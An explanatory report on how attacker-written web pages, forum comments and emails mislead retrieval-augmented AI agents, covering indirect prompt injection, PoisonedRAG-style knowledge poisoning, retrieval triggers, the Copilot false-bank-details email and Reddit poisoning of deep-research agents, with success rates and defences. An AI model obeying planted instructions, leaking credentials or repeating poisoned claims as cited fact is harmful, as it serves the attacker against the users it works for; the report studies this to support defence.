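# Attacker-Written Content in Retrieval-Augmented Agents: What Citations and Warning Labels Prevent

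## How web pages and documents reach an AI answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers a question using documents that a search has just fetched, as well as what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. A model's training data doesn't include yesterday's news, a client's files or a product released last month, so without retrieval the model may invent an answer when asked about them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes retrieval as the default way to fill that gap. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses its own next steps, use retrieval whenever they run a search or open a page.

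Strangers write much of the text that these systems fetch, and some of them have reasons to mislead. In an invented example, a company called Tarnwick sells a space heater, the T4. Someone who sells a rival heater posts on a public forum that Tarnwick recalled the T4 in March after two bedroom fires, though neither the recall nor the fires happened. A week later, a shopper asks an AI agent whether the T4 is safe to leave on overnight.

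### From question to answer

Before the shopper asks anything, a system that searches its own collection cuts the documents into passages and stores each one with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A system that searches the open web leaves most of this work to a search engine.

The system then turns the question into one or more search queries. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual techniques: rewriting the question for clarity, splitting it into sub-questions, adding related terms, or having the model draft a hypothetical answer and searching for text that resembles it. Tang and colleagues distinguish older systems, where the designer fixes the order of these steps in advance, from agents, where the model chooses at run time whether to retrieve, what to retrieve and how often. An agent with a safety question about a heater may well search for "Tarnwick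 T4 recall" without the shopper asking it to.

Next the retriever ranks passages against the query. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common measure for embeddings, cosine similarity:

sim(q, eᵢ) = (q · eᵢ) / (‖q‖ ‖eᵢ‖)

Here q is the embedding of the query and eᵢ is the embedding of passage i. The value approaches 1 as the two embeddings get closer to pointing in the same direction, and the system keeps the k passages with the highest values. No term in the formula represents whether a passage is true or who wrote it. The forum post scores well on a query about a T4 recall because it is about a T4 recall. The maker has no reason to mention a recall that never happened, so its own page may score worse.

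The surviving passages go into the context, the text that the model reads before it writes. Code at this stage may remove duplicates and favour recent sources. In *EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents on small models, the context builder fits the passages to a length budget and inserts numbered citation markers, so the forum post is numbered before the model reads it. The standard template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* then joins everything into one string: an instruction to answer using only the context and to cite sources, the numbered passages with their source labels, and the question. The instruction is meant to stop the model from inventing things, but it also tells the model to set aside what it already knows about heaters, which might have been a useful check in this case.

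Next, the model writes the answer piece by piece. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) explains that in the most common design, the model writes the citation markers by the same process. A marker can therefore be wrong like any other word. The last step is displaying the answer. Google returns grounded answers (answers written from retrieved sources) with annotations that link stretches of text to web addresses, and lets the developer decide how the links appear on screen. The shopper could see the same citation as a legible forum address or as a small raised number.

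### One sequence of tokens

The program that runs an agent can keep its instructions, the user's question and a fetched web page in separate variables, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used model library, describes how software turns a list of messages, each with a role such as "system" or "user", into this sequence. The software often adds special control tokens to show where each message begins or ends. The model then continues the sequence. Two of the documentation's examples, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, started from the same base model but use different markers for the same roles. The markers have meaning for each model only because its later training used them that way.

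*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) represents the model's computation as F(p‖d), where p is the developer's prompt, d is the outside data, and ‖ joins the two end to end. An attacker who writes d can fill it with sentences that look like p.

Databases had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Parameterised queries solve this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. David C doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, he argues that a model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, even when some of the text is marked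 as data.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible when a model maps instructions and data into the same space and nothing outside the model enforces a separation. The result does not rule out defences that work most of the time, and it does not cover architectures that do enforce a separation. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that delimiters, role labels and warnings are useful engineering measures but not a hard security boundary. Experiments are needed to measure how useful they are.

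### The attacker and the two harms

This report considers an attacker who can write one page, comment or document but cannot change the model, its instructions, the search system or anyone else's pages. Guo assumes nearly the same powers and compares the attacker to a contributor who maintains one page or uploads one document. The heater's detractor gets this access by registering a forum account.

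With that account, the detractor can do two different things. One is to add a sentence telling any AI system that reads the thread to do something the shopper never asked for, such as recommending the rival heater or sending the conversation to an outside address. This is indirect prompt injection, and the harm is that the agent obeys the attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. People already knew that users could get a model to ignore its instructions, but the paper pointed out that retrieval lets a third party do so remotely, by leaving new instructions where a search will find them. It demonstrated the attack on Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. Instructions in the page's HTML comments, which visitors don't see, still steered the assistant. These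 demonstrations used early systems and came without success rates, so they show that the attack is possible but give little indication of how often it works now.

The detractor can also simply post the lie that Tarnwick recalled the T4, with a month and a number of fires but no instructions. This is knowledge poisoning, and the harm is that the agent repeats the attacker's claim as fact. Guo cites PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues, as the standard case. A few planted texts lead the model to an answer the attacker chose, provided that the system retrieves them and the model bases its answer on them. A defence that looks for instructions inside data will find none here. The agent gives a false answer even though it searched, read and reported as its developer intended.

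Injection and misinformation overlap. Greshake and colleagues also used hidden instructions to make Bing Chat summarise its search results wrongly, so the injection produced misinformation. They found that the model might run further searches for evidence to support what the attacker had planted. A shopper who reads the answer cannot tell whether injection or misinformation produced it.

Either way, the system must first retrieve the text, which is less certain than many demonstrations imply. Chang, Bao and colleagues report in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026) that ordinary injected text is rarely retrieved by natural queries. They get around this by splitting the planted text into a short trigger fragment that secures retrieval and a second fragment that carries the attack. The trigger achieved near-100% retrieval across 11 benchmarks and 8 embedding models, for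 as little as $0.21 per targeted query. In one test, a single poisoned email got GPT-4o to send out SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to remote computers, more than 80% of the time. GPT-4o is now an old model, and that last figure may not hold for its successors. The retrieval result depends on the embedding models and not on the model that writes the answer, so improving the answering model does not undo it. The heater post may not need a trigger, since it is one of the few pages that discuss a T4 recall.

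### Three pipelines

The simplest way to give an agent retrieved text is **raw text passthrough**, in which the agent receives the text unchanged. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a service for developers who build on Claude models, works this way in its basic form. It places the full text of a page in Claude's context, along with its address, title and retrieval time. Citations are optional. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF about 125,000, and developers can set a limit beyond which the tool cuts the text off.

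"Full text" is still much less than the page. Anthropic's tool does not support sites that build their content with JavaScript. OpenClaw's *Web fetch*, part of the documentation for an open agent program, describes an extractor that tries to isolate the main content, converts it to plain or lightly formatted text and by default keeps at most 20,000 characters. In *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, an independent tester, rhyannonjoy, asked Claude to describe what Anthropic's tool had delivered. The styling code seemed to be gone, but on one short page, navigation menus and similar clutter filled roughly the first 60 to 65% of the characters, by Claude's estimate. A model's description of its own input is rough evidence, but it fits the general pattern of tools delivering a page's text without its visual presentation.

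In the forum thread, a human visitor and the agent see different things. The visitor sees a post in a small box under a username with no history, and if the forum keeps a board for spoof product news and marks it with a banner image, the visitor sees that too. Text extraction drops the image, and an extractor that keeps only the main content may also drop a written notice in the side column. White text on a white background is invisible to the visitor, but extraction strips the styling, so the model reads the text like any other unless the extractor removes it. The agent still gets the forum's address, which helps only if the model takes into account that anyone can post there. It also gets the replies if the extractor keeps them and they fall before the cut-off. The post's exact wording, the address and perhaps another user's objection may therefore give the agent decent grounds for doubt,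 if it uses them. If the post also contains an injected instruction, the agent reads that too, while it has access to all its tools. Anthropic warns developers that using the tool on untrusted input alongside sensitive data risks leaking the data.

The second arrangement is **passthrough with a warning prefix**. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* describes a typical version. The program wraps outside text in markers that label it as external and untrusted, usually with a longer security notice. It also deletes strings that match the control tokens of common self-hosted models, because an attacker could use them to forge system or assistant messages. The agent receives the same text as in raw passthrough, without those strings and with the warning added. This arrangement does not restore any content that extraction had already removed.

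The warning works much better against orders than against false claims. If the forum post contains an order to recommend the rival heater, a notice against obeying outside text directly addresses it. The false recall is a claim, so the agent can believe it without obeying anything. The word "untrusted" might still make the agent more cautious about the claim, but the same notice appears on both the forum post and Tarnwick's own safety page, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one to the other.

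In the third arrangement, a **grounding model** reads the sources and the main agent gets a cited summary. Google describes the search tool in its Gemini command-line agent as returning "a processed summary, not a raw list of search results", and a newer version of its documentation adds that the summary includes the addresses and titles of its sources. Other agents can use the same service, as OpenClaw's *Gemini search* explains. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses a similar arrangement even for a single page. According to Anthropic's tools reference, as quoted by Zyte, a web-scraping company, a small, fast model reads the page and Claude usually receives that model's answer. The reference calls this "lossy by design". The fetch tool Anthropic offers developers has almost the same name but can pass the page through. Shilkov (2025), in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, found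 that Claude Code's search tool kept only the title and address of each result and discarded the date of the page's last update.

A summary discards far more than an extractor does. The main agent receives the grounding model's own even prose instead of the post's wording, and the summary may also omit the username, the objection in the replies and the spoof-news notice, if these reached the grounding model at all. A careful grounding model might write that one forum user claims there was a recall. A less careful one might write that Tarnwick recalled the T4 in March after two fires, and add a link. The link's address would then be the only remaining sign that the claim came from an anonymous user, and the agent would have to consider that address or open it to notice.

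The same loss can help against injected instructions. OpenClaw recommends that users have a separate reader agent, with either no tools or read-only access, summarise untrusted content and pass the summary to the main agent. The reader agent can then do little harm directly, and the main agent never sees the attacker's sentence if the summary omits it. But the attacker's text has still shaped the summary, which comes from part of the system rather than from a stranger's page. A warning placed before the forum post reaches the main agent only if the grounding model repeats it or the surrounding program attaches it again.

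## What a citation can and cannot establish

Suppose the shopper's agent answers that Tarnwick recalled the T4 in March after two bedroom fires, and puts a small linked number after the sentence. Whether that number is worth anything depends on four separate properties:

1. Existence: the link leads to a real page.
2. Support: the page states or entails the claim.
3. Causation: the page led the model to make the claim. Researchers call a citation with this property faithful.
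4. Truth and competence: the claim is true, and whoever wrote the page was in a position to know.

A citation can have any of the first three properties without having the next. For example, a citation to the forum thread has all three, even though the recall described in the thread never happened.

### Existence

Language models sometimes invent links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links that ten commercial systems cited in answers to research queries. They counted a link as invented if it failed to load and the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, had no copy of the page. By that measure, 3 to 13% of the links were invented. The paper calls these figures lower bounds, but the method also counts a link to a real page as invented if the page has gone offline and was never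 archived.

The systems date from 2025 or earlier, and dead links are easy to reduce. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links, the share of cited links that were dead fell below 1%. A smaller model called the same tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged.

A link check won't stop the heater's detractor, whose thread is real. It also doesn't test whether a page is relevant to the sentence that cites it. The agent could link the recall sentence to Tarnwick's safety page, which doesn't mention a recall, and the link would still work. If the agent cites a page that doesn't exist, an attacker can create it afterwards. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, describes adversaries who look for web addresses and package names that models tend to invent, so that they can publish something under those names.

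### Support

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give the standard definition of support. Take a sentence *s* that makes sense on its own once the reader knows the time *t*, and a set of passages *P*. The sentence is attributable to *P* if an ordinary hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm:

"According to *P*, *s*."

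Many sentences in answers don't make sense on their own, so the evaluator first works out what they mean in context. In the paper's example, a chatbot says "he was 25 years old", meaning that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage with his birth date and the album's release date supports the sentence, even if it doesn't state his age.

The forum thread easily passes the support test, because anyone who has read it would agree that, according to the thread, Tarnwick recalled the T4 in March after two bedroom fires. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left factual accuracy out of the test. They assume that the source is a suitable reference and suggest that developers measure source quality separately, so a developer who runs only the support test has done half of what they proposed.

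The test also can't distinguish a careful summary from a careless one, because the sentence passes whether or not it attributes the recall to a forum user.

Even without an attacker, many citations do not support the sentences they are attached to. Guo puts citation correctness for long answers at roughly 0.1 to 0.4 on open-domain benchmarks. Sentences in these answers often combine several sources with information the model learned in training, so no single page supports the whole sentence.

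### Causation

A citation is correct but unfaithful when the page supports the claim but the agent got the claim from somewhere else. For example, the agent may warn the shopper never to leave a space heater running unattended because that advice appeared thousands of times in its training data, and then cite Tarnwick's safety page, which gives the same advice. The mismatch between the claim's source and its citation is harmless here, but it also allows citation laundering, in which an attacker gets a false claim credited to a trusted page.

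Guo tests for causation by deletion. Remove one source, run the model again and see how much the answer changes:

Δᵢ = KL( p(· | Q, S) ‖ p(· | Q, S∖{Sᵢ}) )

Here Q is the question, S is the set of retrieved sources, and p gives the probability of each possible answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if removing source i doesn't change the probabilities. Guo leaves the citation markers out of the calculation so that the score reflects only the answer's content. If the heater thread is the only retrieved page that mentions a recall, removing it should remove the recall from the answer. The method is less reliable when several sources jointly determine the answer. If the detractor had posted the same lie on two forums, deleting either thread would leave the other in place, so both might score close to zero.

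van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model instead. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, simple factual questions in two versions, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same structure. They then copied internal activations, the numbers that the model computes at each layer, from one run into the other to see which of them changed the decision to cite.

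That decision depended largely on matching names. When the document and the question were both about the capital of Uganda, the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The activation at the point where the model produced the answer was not among the most decisive. Strengthening the components involved in the decision recovered over 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on whether the answers were right, which suggests that answering and citing are partly separate processes.

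This result comes from one small model on one kind of question. Matching names was a good cue in that set-up because the irrelevant document was about something else. It would be a poor cue for choosing between the forum thread and Tarnwick's safety page, since both name the T4.

### Truth and competence

A claim can also be true even if its source isn't competent to make it. An anonymous poster might guess correctly that a heater is about to be recalled. Tarnwick knows whether it recalled the T4, but it has a commercial reason to keep quiet about fires. A product-safety regulator with a public list of recalls would be a better source than either. To rank the three, a system needs information about who is in a position to know about recalls, and it can't get that by comparing a sentence with a cited page.

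There may also be no page that says "Tarnwick has not recalled the T4". A system that keeps only sentences it can support with a citation would then keep the false claim of a recall and drop the correct statement that there wasn't one.

### How a system produces and checks citations

The retrieval layer, one of three that Guo distinguishes, determines which sources the model can cite. If the program accepts only links that its own search returned, it can guarantee that every cited source exists, but the model can still cite an attacker's page that ranks well in that search.

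The generation layer attaches the citation. Usually the model writes the citation as part of the answer, but some systems return the text and the source identifiers in separate fields. Others add citations after drafting the answer, so the system can use the whole answer when it chooses a source. None of these designs requires the citation to name the source that led the model to make the claim.

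The verification layer accepts or rejects the citation, typically by using another model to check whether the cited source entails the claim. Some systems also repair citations by substituting the retrieved source that most resembles the sentence. Guo points out that this can make matters worse, because the repaired citation looks right while the attacker's text still determines the answer.

When the citation honestly points to the forum thread, the checker receives the thread and the sentence about the recall. The sentence matches the thread's claim that Tarnwick recalled the T4 in March after two bedroom fires, so the checker correctly approves it. Making the checker stricter or replacing it with a more capable model won't help as long as it compares only these two texts, because they do agree. It would need a third text, such as the regulator's list, and a reason to trust that text more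 than the thread.

MITRE's ATLAS includes this case under "Citations" (AML.T0067.000), part of a broader technique of manipulating parts of a model's response so that users trust it. The entry lists three variants: a made-up citation, a wrong citation, and a correct citation to data that the attacker provided. The first fails on existence, the second fails on support, and the third can pass on existence, support and causation.

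Guo describes the same entry as covering four cases: fabricated citations, substituted citations, faithfully cited poisoned sources, and authority bias. MITRE's text, last revised in May 2026, does not mention authority bias, though adding it is reasonable. Authority bias usually means giving a claim extra weight because its source seems important. Guo cites work in which changing metadata such as authorship labels shifted models' citation behaviour by several percentage points. An attacker who can fake signs of competence may therefore benefit without changing the page's text.

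MITRE illustrates the entry with an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, by researchers at the security company Zenity. Copilot indexed every email that arrived in an inbox, whether or not the recipient opened it. The researchers sent an email containing false bank details for a supplier and disguised instructions for Copilot to use that email as its only source and cite it. An employee who later asked Copilot for the supplier's bank details would get the attacker's bank details instead. Zenity Labs describes the result as an outsider using Copilot as a malicious insider, without access to any compromised account. The citation would have been accurate in the narrow sense that the email existed, contained the bank details and caused the answer.

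### Semantic laundering

The main agent's program may classify a grounding model's summary as a tool result, the same category it uses for a database reading. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that this step gives weak claims undeserved authority. Their paper is a philosophical argument about agent design and includes no experiment.

They start from warrant, meaning whatever entitles someone to believe a claim:

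warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩

A claim's warrant depends on the observations behind it and the inference rules that lead from those observations to the claim. A step can strengthen that warrant only by adding new observations or new validated rules, such as a mathematical derivation or an algorithm proved correct. Passing a claim from one program to another adds neither. Semantic laundering happens when a weakly warranted claim passes through a trusted interface and the system then treats it as strongly warranted, though no step has strengthened it. In one of the paper's examples, a medical "expert" tool that is really another language model returns a diagnosis of pneumonia with a confidence of 0.65. The program stores this guess as an observation and then allows the agent to state it without qualification.

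From this they derive what they call the Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing. It assumes a program that

- treats the agent's statements and the tools' outputs as the same kind of thing;
- accepts every tool result as an observation;
- lets statements written by models affect how firmly it asserts a claim.

An agent can pass its own claim to a tool that contains a second language model, receive agreement, and count that agreement as an observation supporting the claim. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that a stronger second model would not fix this circular reasoning. They propose labelling each tool as an observer (a sensor or database query), a computation (sorting or filtering) or a generator (a language model), and never accepting a generator's output as an observation.

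The diagnosis fits the heater example. The only evidence for a recall is one anonymous post, and the grounding model adds no evidence by writing "Tarnwick recalled the T4 in March" after reading the thread.

The remedy fits less well, because none of the labels suits a web page written by a stranger. A fetch tool can show that the thread contains a sentence about a recall, but not that a recall happened. It still seems to qualify as an observer, because it reports something about the outside world. If a programmer labels it one, the system will reject the grounding model's summary and may admit the raw lie. The paper's sample code requires an observer's result to be "confirmed" before it counts as strong, but doesn't specify what would confirm a web page.

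*Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)* (Bondar, 2026), a draft technical standard, later extended the idea to outside data, which can seem trustworthy because of the interface that delivers it. The draft proposes cryptographic records of where data came from. In this example, such a record could prove that the post came from the forum, but the post's origin is not in dispute.

The rule against generators is also too broad. If a grounding model searches the regulator's list and finds no recall, it has made a new observation, which strengthens warrant by the paper's own definition. A program that ranks all generator output as weak would discard this finding along with the laundered claim. The charge of circularity is too broad for a similar reason, because a second model's agreement provides some information if it has read documents that the first model hasn't.

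The claim that better models can't help depends on Romanchuk and Bondar's stipulation that the quality of the component that generates a statement cannot count towards its warrant. Many philosophers would reject that premise. If a summariser had reported its sources correctly on 990 of 1,000 test pages, most people would take that record as a reason to trust its next summary, at least about what the page says. Romanchuk and Bondar also define a validated rule in a way that excludes anything a model generates by random sampling. Their conclusion follows from these definitions, so it tells us little about models.

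It still seems right, more narrowly, that a hand-off alone is no reason to believe a claim more than before. Experiments are needed to find out whether real agents treat claims as more credible after a hand-off.

### Grounding compared with passthrough

The best argument for grounding is that it makes injecting instructions harder. When a grounding model summarizes the page for the main agent, an attack works only if the grounding model includes the injected instruction in its summary and the main agent then follows it. An order to forward the conversation to a stranger doesn't belong in a summary of heater safety, so a grounding model that summarizes the page properly will leave it out.

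Grounding with citations also lets the shopper trace the claim. Anyone who follows the link to the thread will see an anonymous account and perhaps the reply that calls the story false. Under passthrough, the agent may have the link and never show it. This benefit depends on somebody following the link, but citations can raise trust even when nobody does. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, 2025) found that trust rose even when the citations were random, and fell when participants checked them.

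A grounding model can also compare sources. Given the thread, Tarnwick's page and the regulator's list, it could write that one forum user reports a recall that the official list does not show. Guo's experiments give this some support. When the attack failed, it was most often because the model ignored the planted source and answered from the genuine ones, and this happened more often when two sources rather than one backed the correct answer. These were small open models, and on one of them the strongest planted documents still produced the wrong answer in 68% of cases. An agent under passthrough can make the same comparison if it fetches the same pages, so the grounding model's advantage is that it has a step devoted to the comparison. Neither arrangement helps if the thread is the only page about a T4 recall.

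The first drawback is that the grounding model restates the attacker's claim as the system's own, without the wording that might have raised doubts. Some restating also happens under passthrough, when the main agent answers the shopper, but grounding does it one step earlier, when the main agent could still have detected that something was wrong.

The second drawback is that the grounding model reads the attacker's text directly and can follow the instructions in it. The Copilot case shows what this could look like. The attacker's instructions told the assistant to ignore all other sources and cite the planted email, so the citation became part of the deception. If a grounding model returned such an answer, the main agent would receive a clean summary with a working link and no trace of the instructions that produced it. Under passthrough, the main agent would have received the instructions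 too and might have reported them.

Rewriting does not reliably remove instructions either. MITRE records an attack in which planted text made an email assistant copy the malicious prompt into its own output, where another assistant could retrieve it. An attacker who knows about the grounding model can write text that targets both models.

Which arrangement is safer therefore depends on the harm. A grounding model without tools limits what the first successful injection can do, which helps if the concern is that the agent will obey the detractor. Grounding helps stop the agent from believing the detractor only when the summary keeps the attribution or draws on a better source.

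A designer might try to get both benefits by having the grounding model return the username, the date and a word-for-word quotation, which ordinary code can check against the page. The agent would then have grounds for doubt again. But a quotation repeats the attacker's exact words, so the more of the post the summary preserves, the more room there is for an instruction to reach the agent.

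## Experiments with false pages planted among the sources

An agent that repeats the invented T4 recall and links to the forum thread where it found the claim has cited its source correctly. Researchers have measured how often systems repeat false claims from pages like this. Early experiments filled a system's search results with false texts. More recent ones add a sentence to a page that the system would have read anyway.

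### PoisonedRAG

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, began with two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retriever must return it among the top k passages (the retrieval condition), and a model that reads it alone must give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). They built each planted text P from two parts, one for each condition:

P = S ⊕ I

Here ⊕ joins the parts end to end. I is a false passage of about 30 words that GPT-4 writes to support the attacker's answer. The attacker tests it on a model and asks GPT-4 for another if the model doesn't give that answer. S is meant to get the passage retrieved. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever uses the target question itself as S, which makes the passage closely resemble the question. An attacker with access to the retriever's parameters can optimise S instead, but this improved the results only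 slightly, and sometimes not at all.

Zou and colleagues used 100 factual questions from each of three standard datasets, whose collections held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts, and planted five texts per question. When Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers and the attacker knew nothing about the retriever, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. With GPT-4, it gave the attacker's answer about as often.

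These figures come from an extreme case. The system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five, so on Natural Questions about 96% of the text given to the model was false. The prompt also required a short answer based on the passages, which left little room to report any disagreement between sources.

A more useful test fixed the number of planted texts among the five:

| Planted texts among five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
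|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single false text in five therefore led to the false answer about half the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) claims that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer. This claim and the first row could both be right, though they look inconsistent, because the other four passages were genuine but may not have answered the question. If none of them did, the one planted text outnumbered the texts with the correct answer.

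Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the output, which slightly inflates some of the figures. GPT-4 sometimes set its false passage in an alternate universe to make it plausible, and the answering model sometimes repeated that detail and then gave the real answer too. When people checked the outputs, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. The attack also succeeded less often against an agent that could search repeatedly, with rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three datasets.

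### Getting the page retrieved

Most of these experiments depend on the planted text reaching the model. When Chang and colleagues planted text without the trigger fragment described in the first section, it didn't reach the top five results for any test question in any of their 11 collections.

This obstacle is much lower for a false statement, so an attacker who only wants to be believed can often leave out the trigger. Chang and colleagues planted the same general instruction for every question, so it was unrelated to the question's topic, but a false statement about the T4 is already relevant to questions about the T4. Zou and colleagues tested their false passages without putting the question in front of them. On HotpotQA, 99% of the passages still reached the top five, against 48% on Natural Questions and 36% on MS-MARCO. The attack succeeded on 100%, 69% and 57% of questions respectively.

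Competition matters too. With five retrieved passages, a planted text x gets in when

sim(q, x) > sim(q, d₅)

where q is the question and d₅ is the fifth-best genuine document. Chang and colleagues call the right-hand side the corpus competition level. It averaged about 0.64 in a medical collection where their attack never failed. On MS-MARCO it averaged 0.75 for the questions where the attack worked and could reach 0.82 where it failed. The size of the collection made no visible difference.

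Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate by less than 10 percentage points on most datasets, and an attacker who optimised for several wordings at once recovered the loss. Not knowing the embedding model hindered attackers more. Triggers built for one small Qwen model reached the top five results of an OpenAI model only 10% of the time, although triggers built for OpenAI's model averaged 74% across the models tested. Chang and colleagues tested only retrieval by embeddings, not systems that add keyword search or re-rank the results with a second model, so the near-100% retrieval rate shouldn't be taken as a figure for web search.

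### Thirteen words on a forum page

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested an attack that needs neither a new page nor a trigger. Deep-research agents run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations. The searches vary from run to run, but the three researchers, at Cornell Tech, noticed that the same forum threads and videos kept turning up. For a set Q of related questions, they score a page u by its recurrence:

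ρ(u; Q) = (number of questions in Q for which the agent retrieves u) / |Q|

An attacker looks for a page with high recurrence that anyone can write on, and adds a comment there.

Zhang and colleagues ran 176 questions on 11 topics, from cancelling a broadband contract to buying cryptocurrency, through three open-source agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink). GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, wrote the reports. Sites with user-written content supplied 17 to 23% of the URLs the agents retrieved, and more than half of those URLs were on Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, every agent retrieved at least one user-written page for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product comparison.

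A program called GEOSTORM sat between each agent and a Google search service, so nothing false went onto the live web. GEOSTORM added the planted text to what the agent received only when a target page appeared in the real results. Otherwise, the agent got the ordinary results.

In the main test, the agents received only search snippets of about 25 words each. The planted text added about 13 words and promoted something that doesn't exist, such as a restaurant or a dating app. A second test used whole Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the end.

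| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| One snippet altered: agent received the text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report named the invention, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Same, only runs that received the text | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Three snippets altered: named it, all runs | 40.9% | 45.8% | 32.8% |
| Same, only runs that received the text | 61.9% | 52.4% | 41.7% |
| Full threads: named it, all runs | 18.8% | 30.7% | 18.3% |
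| Same, only runs that received the text | 52.5% | 40.6% | 29.7% |

The third row gives the study's best-known result, that 38 to 51% of reports name the invention when the search returns the altered page. The abstract wrongly describes this as the share of reports that cite the planted text, and it omits the condition that the search returned the page. Over all runs, the range is 22 to 37%. Help Net Security's news report, *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy*, describes the result correctly. The figure of up to 62% for several altered pages is subject to the same condition.

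In one example, a 12-word plug for a fictional Austin restaurant, Sol Azteca, went into the snippet of a real Reddit thread. Co-STORM's report then called Sol Azteca "highly recommended" for authentic Mexican food and cited the thread. The link works, the thread contains the recommendation, and the thread is where the agent got it. But a reader would take "highly recommended" to mean that several people had recommended it, and there was only one comment. (An OmniThink report credited similar praise to the websites of two real restaurants, an error of the kind that the next section covers.)

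In the full-thread test, the planted words made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of all the text the agents retrieved. Once retrieved, they were still almost as effective as in the other test, and slightly more effective on Co-STORM. None of the three agents removes suspicious passages from a page it has accepted, so a long genuine discussion gave little protection. The comparison between the two tests is imperfect, though, because the full-thread test used ten times as many planted words and altered three pages.

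The topic made a large difference. When Co-STORM received the planted text, it named the invented brunch spot in 89% of reports but the invented cryptocurrency in only 30%, and STORM never named the cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues guess that an unknown coin meets more scepticism than an unknown roadside service. Each topic had few usable runs, so the percentages are imprecise.

Agents hardly ever retrieved a suitable user-written page for general questions about supplements. After moderators of supplement forums reported real attempts at manipulation, Zhang and colleagues ran 460 questions about supplements with little good evidence behind them. Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 of these questions and named a nonexistent compound in 46 reports (10% of all 460). Zhang and colleagues describe these as recommendations, but they only searched the reports for the compound's name.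 The report they print as an example says that some users had switched to the compound, which at least tells the reader whose opinion it is.

Parts of the set-up favoured the attacker. Zhang and colleagues chose their target pages from logs of the agents' own searches, and a real attacker would have to approximate those logs. In the snippet test, they also assumed that a search engine would put the new comment in its snippet, though it may well pick a different part of the thread. They did not measure how long such comments would survive moderation. But placing the text at the end of the threads worked against the attacker, since agents that shorten a long page usually cut the end.

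They didn't attack any commercial agent, because that would have meant publishing false content. Instead, they counted citations to user-written sites, which made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% (three of 748) in OpenAI Deep Research's. OpenAI's product may be much less exposed, but it could also read such pages without citing them. A BBC reporter's test of live products, described in a later section, gives more direct evidence.

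### One false page among true ones

An agent that finds a false page could also find the true ones and compare them. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested whether agents do this. They had GPT-5 generate four miniature webs with 15,476 articles on 77 sites, all about invented companies, people and events, so that no model could answer from memory. They also dropped any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions.

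Each agent could search and read for up to 100 rounds. In the attacked version, one false article appeared at the top of the first page of results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. Five other OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 took the same test, and o3, o1 and GPT-4o had similar drops. The true articles were still available, and more reading would have exposed the false claim, because it usually appeared in just one article while true claims appeared in several independent ones. The agents rarely searched further, and they stayed highly confident in their wrong answers.

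This is a hard test in some respects. First place is the best position an attacker could get. The sites were invented, so agents could not rely on what they knew about a publisher's reputation. The false article gave a detailed answer in one place, while no single true article contained the complete answer. An agent that stops at the first satisfactory page would do badly here even if it could judge sources well. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) similarly assumes that at least one of the attacker's pages appears in the results of every relevant search, but its attacker has no access to government or university sites or to Wikipedia.

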